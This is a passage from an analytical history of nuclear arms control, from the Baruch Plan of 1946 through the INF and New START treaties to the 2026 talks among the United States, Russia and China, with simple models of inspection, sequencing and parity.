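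Moscow objected to that omission. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process. Baruch's survey made the order of steps worse for the Soviet Union. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, observed that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. Washington was asking for information on both before it decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have withdrawn after the survey having given up very little.

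Gromyko's proposal shifted the risk to the United States, which would have had to destroy its bombs before it could know what Soviet laboratories were doing. The United States had sent most of its wartime army home and relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe.

In disarmament, the state that concedes first may get nothing back. Suppose a completed agreement is worth 3 to each state and an unfinished one brings no benefit. If one state makes its whole concession first, the other can stop there and keep an advantage worth 4. Because 4 is more than 3, neither will go first, though both want the agreement. If they trade concessions in ten equal steps, a state that stops while one step ahead gains only 0.4, so both have a reason to finish.

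Conceding in small steps works only if states can divide their concessions into pieces of comparable value. This was difficult because a government that gives up a bomb can build another, but one that hands over a map of its uranium mines cannot take the information back. Washington and Moscow also disagreed on how many American bombs or factories such a map was worth. The dispute was therefore both a commitment problem, because neither state could credibly promise to continue after the other had conceded, and a bargaining problem over the order of the stages.

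American officials disagreed about the order too. In December 1945 the State Department drafted a plan in which a later stage could begin before an earlier one was complete. Byrnes left key passages on stages out of the proposal he took to Moscow that month. Truman was upset, and Byrnes had to put them back.

### Inspection inside the Soviet Union

The United States knew so little about the Soviet bomb programme that the first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most of its intelligence officers and military planners. In 1946 it wanted inspectors on the ground, but Gromyko replied at the end of July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control (Papers Past, *Atomic Energy Control*).

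Soviet secrecy also gave some protection against attack. Generals including Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, but American planners had immense difficulty choosing targets, and a survey of Soviet mines and plants would have helped them. Truman never adopted a policy of preventive war, but the Soviet government could not be sure that he wouldn't. This was a severe case of the transparency–security trade-off, and Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have satisfied the American government without appearing to threaten the Soviet government's existence.

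Inspection was also risky for the United States. The country had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and a rival that learned how few there were might have feared them less.

Later documents show that both governments understood the problem. Coe and Vaynman quote a 1951 estimate in which the CIA called protecting American secrets and getting the most disclosure from the Soviet Union "largely contradictory" aims. The CIA expected the Soviet Union to gain heavily from detailed inspection of atomic research, but thought the United States would learn more about general conditions, because Soviet society was so closed. In a 1959 proposal to the UN, the Soviet Union likewise warned that inspectors admitted before disarmament was complete might collect information that harmed national security. Neither document is direct evidence of what anyone thought in 1946.

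The Soviet position on inspection shifted in autumn 1946. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the delegation, warned that the position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a call for permanent international control with "special inspection bodies", according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his cables with Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov. Molotov had proposed the change because the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for not addressing control. The change therefore seems to reflect a wish to win the argument more than a new willingness to admit inspectors, whom Stalin had always opposed.

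### Who owns the dangerous plants

Lilienthal's consultants hoped to depend less on inspection. A plant that enriches uranium for a reactor can also enrich it for a bomb, so an inspector in a national plant has to work out where the uranium is going. If only an international authority may run such plants, finding any other plant proves a violation. Acheson's committee thought an agency with "merely police-like powers" had little hope of providing security.

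The consultants also planned for failure. The authority would spread its plants among countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, none would have a decisive lead. This required the United States to give up the lead it already had. The Soviet Union doubted that the authority would be truly international. Skobel'tsyn wrote that it would be "in reality, probably… American", which was a reasonable guess because the United States had most of the expertise and many friends at the UN. An authority that controlled Soviet uranium could have held back Soviet industry as well as Soviet weapons, and no promise made in 1946 could guarantee how it would behave later. This was again a commitment problem, made worse by each side's concern for its relative power.

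Baruch's decision to leave mining and refining to private firms may have reassured American business, but it brought back some of the dependence on inspection that the consultants had tried to avoid. The consultants' own design also wrongly assumed that the authority could "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could make weapons from it.

### Punishment and the veto

Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack. He feared that the Soviet Union would break the treaty and then veto any action against itself. Gromyko said in July that the Security Council could impose sanctions under the Soviet plan, but he would not give up the veto. The Soviet Union had reason to keep it, because only Poland joined it in abstaining in the Commission, and without a veto a similar majority could have authorised a war against it.

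Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto was the wrong issue for Baruch to fight over. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council did. Abolishing the veto would not have made anyone more willing to fight, so Baruch's clause did little to solve the real problem of enforcement. But he had told the American public that the clause was essential, which made it hard to give up, much as the buyer in Schelling's example makes it hard to raise his offer by betting that he won't.

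### Interests, bargaining or propaganda

One explanation is that the two governments wanted incompatible things. Many American officials believed they needed the bomb to defend Europe and gain diplomatic leverage. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build his own in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the American plan. If each government preferred having the bomb to any agreement the other could accept, they shared the goal of international control only in their public statements.

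Fearon instead reads the early Cold War arms competition as a costly standoff in which each side held out for better terms. His main evidence is from the 1950s. In June 1955 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". Dulles thought American military potential gave the United States bargaining power that it should not give up for little in return. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had concluded that American officials in this period preferred an arms race to any conceivable agreement. Fearon answers that Dulles and President Eisenhower knew the race was costly but expected the Soviet Union to back down first.

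The events of 1946 partly fit a war of attrition. An American war plan of the period assumed that the US atomic monopoly would probably last until 1956, and Stalin thought he could catch up, so both sides had a reason to wait. But in a war of attrition each side must also prefer the other's terms to no agreement, and there is little evidence from 1946 that either did. Baruch's team would accept only a deal in which the United States made no substantial compromise, and the cables that the Wilson Center describes cover wording and tactics, not terms on which Stalin would stop building a bomb.

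The third explanation is that neither offer was sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the American administration had lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviets were doing the same while trying to learn about the American programme. But the effort began sincerely. Lilienthal's consultants expected only to list alternatives and were surprised to agree on a plan.

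Their official supporters were less united. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, signed the letter recommending the report, although he believed that the United States could give up the bomb only after there was an enforceable ban on war. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that officials can come to back radical proposals when a technology is frightening, but may withdraw their support when they are first asked to make a real concession.

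Propaganda was probably a result of the other obstacles rather than a separate cause. A government that expects no acceptable deal can still try to make its rival take the blame, and Baruch's team wanted the Soviet Union to be blamed if the talks failed. That leaves incompatible interests as the strongest explanation. The dispute over which steps should come first meant that neither side had to find out whether the other would have compromised.

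### Could another offer have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. If an agreement had to overcome three independent obstacles, with a 30 per cent chance of overcoming each, its overall chance would have been less than 3 per cent. Removing one obstacle entirely would have raised that only to 9 per cent. The real obstacles were connected, so a fairer sequence of steps might also have eased distrust. Even so, Zaidi and Dafoe think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or military parity between the United States and the Soviet Union.

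Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". He had worked for Stalin and knew the negotiations from the inside, but he spoke with hindsight. The Soviet crash programme, like any arms build-up, does not by itself show that Stalin would have refused limits. Historians also have far fewer Soviet records than American ones.

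A better American estimate of the Soviet programme might have changed Washington's offer. Suppose the monopoly was worth 1 unit a year to the United States and an agreement was worth 5 units in total. In 1946, an official who expected the monopoly to last until 1956 would have valued it at 10 and refused an agreement, while one who expected it to end in 1949 would have valued it at 3 and accepted. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But Zaidi and Dafoe believe that more alarming and more precise intelligence would also have made a preventive strike more likely.

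In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr met President Roosevelt and urged him to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks before anyone had a weapon. The meeting achieved little, and it made Roosevelt suspect that Bohr was a security risk. An offer at that stage would have come before Stalin's crash programme, but there is no evidence that Stalin would have accepted it.

By 1946 the most promising untried offer was probably an early halt to American bomb production in exchange for Soviet disclosure in matching steps. This would have addressed *Pravda*'s complaint, and Washington would have learned more from a refusal than it did from the argument about the veto. The Soviet response to a later idea, quotas on atomic production, gives some reason to doubt that Moscow would have accepted. In November 1948, nine months before the first Soviet bomb test, a draft directive told Soviet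 delegates that quotas were of no use without a prohibition of atomic weapons, according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*.

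## How did Washington and Moscow reach binding nuclear limits?

The plan of 1946 would have put every uranium mine, enrichment plant and bomb under international control. The United States and the Soviet Union later accepted much narrower limits. From 1963 onwards, they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground, restrict missile defences, cap long-range missiles and bombers, and scrap one class of missile. They never limited their total stockpiles or their short-range nuclear weapons, and no treaty required either of them to dismantle any warheads.

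| Treaty | Main limit | Monitoring | Entry into force | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | No tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water | Unilateral | October 1963 | Still in force |
| SALT I interim agreement | Freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | Unilateral | October 1972 | Expired October 1977 |
| ABM Treaty | Two missile-defence sites each, later one | Unilateral | October 1972 | US withdrawal, June 2002 |
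| SALT II | 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers each, falling to 2,250 | Mostly unilateral | Never | – |
| INF Treaty | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections, data exchange and satellites | June 1988 | US withdrawal, August 2019 |
| START I | 6,000 long-range warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Inspections, data exchange and satellites | December 1994 | Expired December 2009 |
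| Moscow Treaty | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed long-range warheads each | None of its own | June 2003 | Replaced by New START, 2011 |
| New START | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | Inspections, data exchange and satellites | February 2011 | Expired February 2026 |

### The number of inspections

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testting while they negotiated a permanent ban. The Soviet Union resumed in August 1961 and the United States followed within days, but the talks went on. The hardest problem was detecting underground tests. An atmospheric explosion spreads radioactive debris that other countries can detect from far away, but an underground one can look like a small earthquake, so American officials wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors.

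By the end of 1962 the dispute was over how many inspections to allow each year. The United States had asked for 12 to 20, but Kennedy (1963) said in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that it would now accept eight to ten. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three. He believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had already agreed to two to four in conversations with a Soviet deputy minister. Dean denied this and pointed out that no interpreter had been present, according to *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a digest of U.S. State Department records. The Americans later came down to seven, according to the reference article *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, but the Soviet Union would not go above three.

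It is not obvious why Washington and Moscow, which were arguing over three or seven inspections, could not settle on five. Suppose that seismometers left 100 unexplained tremors a year in the Soviet Union, and that one of them was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would find it 3 per cent of the time with three visits and 7 per cent of the time with seven. If better instruments cut the list to 20, the chances would rise to 15 and 35 per cent. Better instruments would therefore have improved detection more than raising the number of visits from three to seven.

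Khrushchev said that more than three inspections would amount to spying. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precautions against espionage on the way to a site, and mentioned Congress's concern. The transparency–security trade-off can explain why the Soviet government disliked inspections, but three visits would have posed much the same kind of risk as five. Both leaders had probably also become attached to numbers they had defended at home.

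In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. The negotiators turned to an American and British draft from the previous August that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They initialled a treaty ten days after the talks opened. They reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, which they could not monitor from a distance, but this also made the treaty much less demanding. In August 1963, before the Senate had voted on the treaty, American officials were already preparing a series of larger underground tests.

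### From missiles to launchers

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing levels. It asked for extensive inspections on Soviet territory, and Moscow refused. Coe and Vaynman cite a government discussion in which American officials worried that inspections of re-entry vehicles, the casings that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, might reveal how American warheads worked. But they also thought they could not confirm Soviet compliance without inspections, so no version of the freeze was acceptable.

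Eight years later, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a similar freeze without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites. A satellite can photograph a missile silo because the silo is large, stays in one place and takes a long time to build, but it cannot photograph a missile inside a warehouse. The negotiators therefore limited silos and submarine launch tubes instead of missiles, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

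Satellites cannot be the whole explanation. The United States had been photographing Soviet missile sites from space since 1960, so the satellite explanation depends on how much the pictures improved after 1964. The Soviet Union was also far behind in missiles in 1964 and had caught up by 1972. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that an early freeze would have locked in the Soviet disadvantage. Because satellite photography and the missile balance changed over the same years, comparing 1964 with 1972 cannot establish which mattered more. But the limits of satellite photography explain why negotiators switched from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, which Soviet parity does not.

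SALT I counted launchers, which left both countries free to put more warheads on each missile. In the 1970s the United States put the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads, into 550 silos that had held single-warhead missiles. This raised the number of warheads in those silos from 550 to 1,650. The Soviet Union also began to put several warheads on each missile.

### Arms control for advantage

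The same talks produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. A common argument for it was that limits on missile defences would preserve deterrence. But Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, found that some American officials who supported the treaty hoped to gain an advantage from it. He identifies disarmament, stability and military advantage as distinct purposes of arms control. A government can pursue all three in one treaty because its officials want different things.

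Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defence secretary, and his deputy David Packard believed that American electronics would eventually produce a much better missile defence than anything the Soviet Union could build. They wanted to build a twelve-site system called Safeguard. The Senate split 50–50 on its first phase in August 1969, and it passed only on the vice president's vote. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not soon pay for twelve sites, so they backed a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the low number of sites Congress would fund. When Congress later seemed willing to pay for more, they asked for four American sites to one Soviet site, but Moscow insisted on equal numbers and got them.

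Laird and Packard's side did win other terms. The United States could keep testing defences at agreed ranges, and research on more exotic designs remained legal. Officials who wanted an advantage also insisted on a clause allowing a country to withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake, although the Soviet delegation thought this unnecessary. The United States used the clause in December 2001, after Russia refused to amend the treaty. Maurer calls the withdrawal the natural culmination of the treaty's founding principles.

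That account is slightly too simple, because thirty years passed between the signing of the ABM Treaty and the withdrawal from it, and the later officials had their own reasons, such as concern about missiles in smaller hostile states. Maurer's evidence is also mostly American, and he describes the evidence on Soviet motives as limited and mixed. Still, the treaty shows that rivals can sign a limit without agreeing on its purpose, if each expects to do well under it.

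### The factory gate

Intermediate-range missiles were harder to monitor than missiles in silos. The Soviet SS-20, which could reach much of Europe, travelled on a launcher that could move at night and hide from satellites. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections in the first round of talks on these weapons, from 1980 to 1983. Soviet officials expected the inspectors to study permitted weapons as well as banned ones.

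American officials also came to fear that Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods in American plants. Critics in Washington nicknamed the inspection plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because Soviet inspectors could have demanded to visit a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA suggested doing without on-site inspections altogether.

The hardest site to monitor was a Soviet factory that made both the banned SS-20 and the SS-25, which the treaty would permit. The two missiles had identical first stages, but the X-ray sensor described earlier could tell them apart by measuring their second stages, which had different dimensions. The final Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty allowed permanent monitoring at the gates of one factory in each country, along with short-notice visits to listed sites. Everyone involved understood that the Soviet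 Union could still hide some violations.

Soviet leaders had meanwhile changed their minds about inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, warned that inspectors in Europe would see how disorganised Soviet divisions were, which he called "all that shame". The civilian leaders outvoted him. They had decided that the armed forces were mainly protecting themselves from embarrassment. At one point Soviet negotiators offered to let inspectors inside missile factories when the Americans were asking only to have them stand at the gates.

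Coe and Vaynman argue that the first round failed because the trade-off looked severe and the second succeeded because it had come to look mild. Their account fits 1987 well, when the two sides were still arguing over inspections in the last month, after settling the limits themselves. It fits 1983 less well, because disagreement over terms would probably have made those talks fail even if inspections had posed no danger. The United States wanted neither side to have such missiles, while the Soviet Union wanted to count British and French missiles too. In 1982 the two chief negotiators sketched a compromise of 75 launchers each in Europe, and both capitals rejected it. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, as the new American missiles began to arrive.

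### Reykjavik

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986, after the first round of INF talks had failed and before the second succeeded. Both saw abolishing nuclear weapons as a long-term aim. They discussed eliminating long-range weapons within ten years, and at one point both said they would be willing to eliminate all nuclear weapons.

Gorbachev would agree only if the United States confined work on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defence programme, to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

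Reagan saw missile defence as insurance in case a country cheated after abolition. But missile defence becomes more valuable to an attacker as arsenals shrink. Suppose a surprise attack destroys 90 per cent of a country's warheads and the attacker's defence then stops 90 per cent of the rest. A country that began with 10,000 warheads could still land 100, whereas one that began with 1,000 could land only 10. As the Soviet Union disarmed, even an imperfect American defence would at some point have endangered its ability to retaliate.

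Reagan offered to share the missile-defence technology. Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share milking machines. The offer also faced a commitment problem, because Reagan would leave office in January 1989 and nobody could make a later president hand over the country's most advanced defences.

The restriction might have done little harm to the United States. Maurer notes that the new technologies were still too immature to justify testing when Reagan left office. Reagan did not know that in advance, and Richard Perle, a Pentagon official at the summit, advised him that confining the programme to the laboratory would kill it.

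A compromise on SDI would not have been enough to abolish nuclear weapons, because Reagan and Gorbachev had not settled how to verify abolition or what other nuclear-armed states would do. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making an INF agreement depend on SDI. The two governments signed one that December, which suggests that linking the issues had been delaying a deal they could otherwise have made.

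### When adversaries sign

Political change in one country can make its rivals more willing to risk a treaty. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that adversaries are more likely to sign one when a new leader, a cabinet reshuffle or public unrest makes them less sure of each other. This is surprising because political scientists usually associate uncertainty with conflict.

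Suppose, for example, that a deal is worth 3 to a state if its rival complies, and that having no deal is worth 0. If the rival cheats, the state loses 4 without monitoring, 3 with regular reports and 1 with inspectors, because monitoring lets it discover the cheating sooner. Reports also reduce the state's payoff by 0.15 and inspections by 0.8, mostly because they reveal secrets.

| Chance that the rival will comply | Informal restraint | Treaty with reports | Treaty with inspections | Best choice |
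|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 10% | −3.30 | −2.55 | −1.40 | No deal |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.15 | 0.20 | Treaty with inspections |
| 70% | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.00 | Treaty with reports |
| 90% | 2.30 | 2.25 | 1.80 | Informal restraint |

A state may sign a treaty because it has become less certain whether its rival would comply, even if it does not trust that rival. If it was almost sure the rival would cheat, doubt may lead it to accept a treaty with inspections, which Vaynman calls "risking". She uses "hedging" for a state that needed no treaty because it was almost sure its rival would comply, but finds a lightly monitored one worthwhile once it has a little doubt.

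Vaynman opens with the INF Treaty. On 10 September 1987, Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. In late 1986, Gorbachev's advisers had written memos about Reagan's declining popularity, his party's election losses and the Iran–Contra scandal over secret arms sales. Vaynman thinks these doubts on both sides probably made the treaty possible.

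The example does not show whether uncertainty about Gorbachev or evidence that he was friendlier led to the treaty. He was new, but he was also making real concessions, so Kydd's model of costly signals would explain the treaty equally well. It would be easier to distinguish Vaynman's argument from Kydd's in a case where a new leader gave no sign of being friendlier and a treaty still followed. As Vaynman accepts, SALT I shows that adversaries can also sign agreements when both have established leaders.

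### Counting warheads under New START

START I extended on-site inspections to long-range missiles and bombers. New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, simplified the system and lowered the limits. Each country could have no more than:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed long-range missiles and bombers;
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers;
- 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not deployed.

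The treaty counted the warheads actually on each missile, but counted each bomber as one warhead no matter how many weapons it could carry. SIPRI also counts weapons stored at bomber bases, so its higher totals for 2026 do not by themselves show that either country broke the limit.

Twice a year, each government gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number, and the governments notified each other when they moved or converted one. Each side could conduct up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons.

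At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts opened it. The warheads could stay under covers that hid their design, because the inspectors only had to count them. If the hosts said a covered object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

Inspectors checked only one missile per visit, but repeated visits could expose widespread cheating. Suppose that a government had put extra warheads on one missile in five and that inspectors chose missiles at random. They would have a 20 per cent chance of detecting the cheating in one visit and an 89 per cent chance over ten. If the government had cheated on only one missile in fifty, the chance over ten visits would fall to 18 per cent, but the government would also have gained much less. The host revealed little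 beyond the number of warheads, so the inspections provided most of the transparency required without creating much danger.

The treaty did not cover stored warheads or short-range weapons. They are small and easy to move, and checking them would require access to storage bunkers that both armed forces consider very sensitive.

### Two-thirds of the Senate

A treaty also needs political support at home. The American constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block a treaty when all 100 attend. The Senate approved the 1963 test ban by 80 votes to 19, the INF Treaty by 93 to 5 and New START by 71 to 26.

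The two-thirds rule makes monitoring harder to negotiate. Suppose each senator requires a treaty to offer some minimum chance of detecting cheating, and these minimums are spread evenly from 0 to 90 per cent. A treaty that offered a 46 per cent chance would satisfy 51 senators, but satisfying 67 would require about 60 per cent. In the earlier example, inspections that detected more than 50 per cent of attempts to cheat were unsafe for the inspected state, so the two states could find a treaty that would win a majority but not one that would win two-thirds.

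Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. The Senate debate centred on whether the United States could detect Soviet cheating, according to a study cited by Coe and Vaynman. The United States had just lost listening posts in Iran that it used to follow Soviet missile tests. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, which never took place. Better monitoring might have helped SALT II before the invasion, but probably not after it. Both governments kept roughly to the treaty's limits until 1986 even though it was never ratified.

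In October 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 by 51 votes to 48. It would have banned the underground tests that the 1963 treaty still allowed. Opponents said that other countries could hide small tests and that the United States might need to test its own ageing warheads. Better seismometers could have answered the first objection, but not the second. The treaty has still not entered into force, as the Nuclear Museum notes, because the United States and several other countries have not ratified it.

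### How much did the treaties change?

Governments mostly kept these treaties while they were in force. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1996 that such compliance may show only that governments avoid ambitious treaties. They were answering scholars who believed that most violations came from unclear rules or a lack of means to comply, so treaties needed little punishment. Downs and his colleagues proposed judging a treaty by its depth, meaning how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. A state usually gains more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so the punishment has to be stronger.

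SALT I required little of the United States. The Americans had stopped adding missile silos in 1967, when they reached 1,054, so a freeze at that number required no change. The Soviet Union gave up more because it was still building. But the world's total nuclear inventory kept growing for another fourteen years.

After signing the 1963 test ban, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union permanently stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. France and China did not sign, and continued atmospheric testing until 1974 and 1980 respectively. This contrast is imperfect evidence of the treaty's effect, because the countries that signed were readier to move their tests underground. Underground testing increased after the treaty, according to EBSCO. The treaty therefore did a great deal to reduce radioactive fallout but very little to slow weapons development.

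The INF Treaty was much deeper. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, many of them only a few years old. They probably would not both have done this without an agreement. As Downs and his colleagues would expect of a deeper treaty, it also brought the most intrusive inspections the two countries had yet accepted. Those inspections ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

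The treaties on long-range forces can directly account for less than a third of the fall in the world's nuclear inventory since 1986. That fall, of 83 per cent or about 58,000 warheads, is the strongest apparent evidence for deep cooperation. In 1990 each superpower had a little over 10,000 long-range warheads under START's counting rules, and New START allowed each of them 1,550. The treaties would account for roughly 17,000 warheads if they caused that whole reduction and the two governments dismantled every warhead they removed.

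Much of the rest came as the Cold War ended, including reciprocal cuts that Washington and Moscow announced in 1991 without a treaty. Britain and France also reduced their arsenals in this period, although no treaty required it. The inspections and data exchanges may have helped indirectly, since a government that can count its rival's missiles has less reason to keep spare weapons in case it has underestimated them. But a large share of the retired warheads were short-range or stored weapons that no treaty limited, and both governments gave them up once they no longer expected to fight a war in Europe.

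## Why has no treaty replaced New START?

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no binding limits on their long-range nuclear forces. The treaty allowed one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. The limits applied until the treaty expired, but the system for checking them had broken down years earlier.

### How the treaty ended

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the treaty's limits. He said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly wanted Russia's defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*. The transparency–security trade-off makes that reason somewhat plausible. But refusing inspections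 was also a way to punish the United States for arming Ukraine, and we can't tell from Putin's statement which motive mattered more.

In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to the treaty's central limits for a year after it expired. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied. On 4 February Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control was impossible without China. Kimball (2026), in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, took this as confirmation that Trump would let the limits lapse. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for arms control agreements.

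American and Russian officials also discussed a six-month understanding during talks in Abu Dhabi that week. The Kremlin's spokesman said any extension would have to be formal. Hürriyet Daily News' *US urges three-way Russia, China nuclear deal, after treaty ends* quotes the White House spokeswoman as answering "Not to my knowledge" when asked whether the two governments had agreed to keep to the old terms.

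The remaining limits are informal and conditional. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did. As in the assurance game, such restraint lasts only while each side expects it of the other, and neither can now check very well. In *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), Jeffrey Lewis says that American submarines could go to sea with more warheads on their missiles and the Russians would not know. The two governments no longer have agreed definitions of what to count.

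### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American officials met Russian and Chinese delegations separately in Geneva in late February. One of the Americans called the talks "a little bit more substantive" than earlier meetings in Washington, TRT World reported. In April Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the United States had given Russia and China detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reports that diplomatic sources could not confirm that a written proposal existed.

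American and Chinese accounts of the leaders' meetings also differ. Trump said he raised "denuclearization" with Xi in Beijing in May and received "a very positive response", but the Chinese foreign minister's statement on the visit did not mention nuclear arms control. In September the White House said Trump had pressed Xi for three-way negotiations, but the Chinese account did not mention this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026).

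At Shenzhen on 19 November the three presidents promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". Their declaration also covers UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. It contains no limits on nuclear forces and no steps towards any. Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the promised dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. Kang reported that Xi did propose regular high-level exchanges and a crisis-communication mechanism. By comparison, in their 1987 summit statement Reagan and Gorbachev welcomed an agreement to open a nuclear risk reduction centre in each capital.

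Trump said more specifically on Fox News that morning that the Chinese had told him they would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi's published remarks called for abolition but left out China's usual condition that the others make deep cuts first. This might be the start of a Chinese offer, but the figure rests on Trump's word, and omitting the condition does not commit China to anything.

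A week later, Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov said no separate three-way consultations on nuclear risks were planned yet, according to Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026). He added that the foreign ministries could arrange further steps themselves.

### What each government asks for

| Government | Terms | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Limits that cover China and all Russian nuclear weapons, including short-range ones | It may soon face two nuclear rivals of similar strength |
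| China | Deep American and Russian cuts first, and a promise by the P5 not to use nuclear weapons first | Its arsenal is much smaller |
| Russia | The old limits for a year while talks go on, and Britain and France in any multilateral talks | The extra year would give time to negotiate a successor |

Rubio, in *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control*, calls agreements between Washington and Moscow alone "obsolete". Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, set out the American terms in Geneva the day after New START expired. He said the treaty had covered almost all deployed American weapons but only a fraction of Russia's (*Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026). It left out thousands of short-range Russian weapons, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo. Trump has been more flexible. In January he told *The New York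 Times* that he would like China to join but "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese".

China's ambassador for disarmament, Shen Jian, said it was not "fair, reasonable or realistic" to expect China to join three-way talks. China instead proposes that the P5 agree not to use nuclear weapons first. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that critics call this unenforceable. It is hard to verify in peacetime whether a government would keep such a promise during a war.

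The Council also reports that Russian officials have pushed for Britain and France to join any multilateral talks. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the same two arsenals in the early 1980s. But Putin's offer of September 2025 concerned only Russia and the United States, so Russia evidently doesn't require British and French participation in every deal. It may be raising the issue mostly in response to the American demand that China take part. Britain and France have resisted, partly by arguing, as China does, that their arsenals are small.

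### The arithmetic of parity

Even governments that all ask for equality can ask for incompatible things. Suppose that the United States wants at least as many weapons as Russia and China together, and each of them wants at least as many as the United States. If U, R and C stand for the three arsenals, then

U ≥ R + C, R ≥ U and C ≥ U.

If Russia and China each have at least as many warheads as the United States, their combined total is at least twice the American one. The United States wants at least as many as the two combined, so all three demands can be met only if no country has any warheads. Otherwise, each increase leads to demands for another. If all three began at 1,550, the United States would want 3,100. Russia and China would then want 3,100 each, and the United States would want 6,200.

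The demands of the United States and Russia can be incompatible even if China does not seek parity. If Russia insists on matching the United States, and the United States insists on matching Russia and China combined, both can get what they want only if China has no nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow could then keep any number, as long as it was the same for both.

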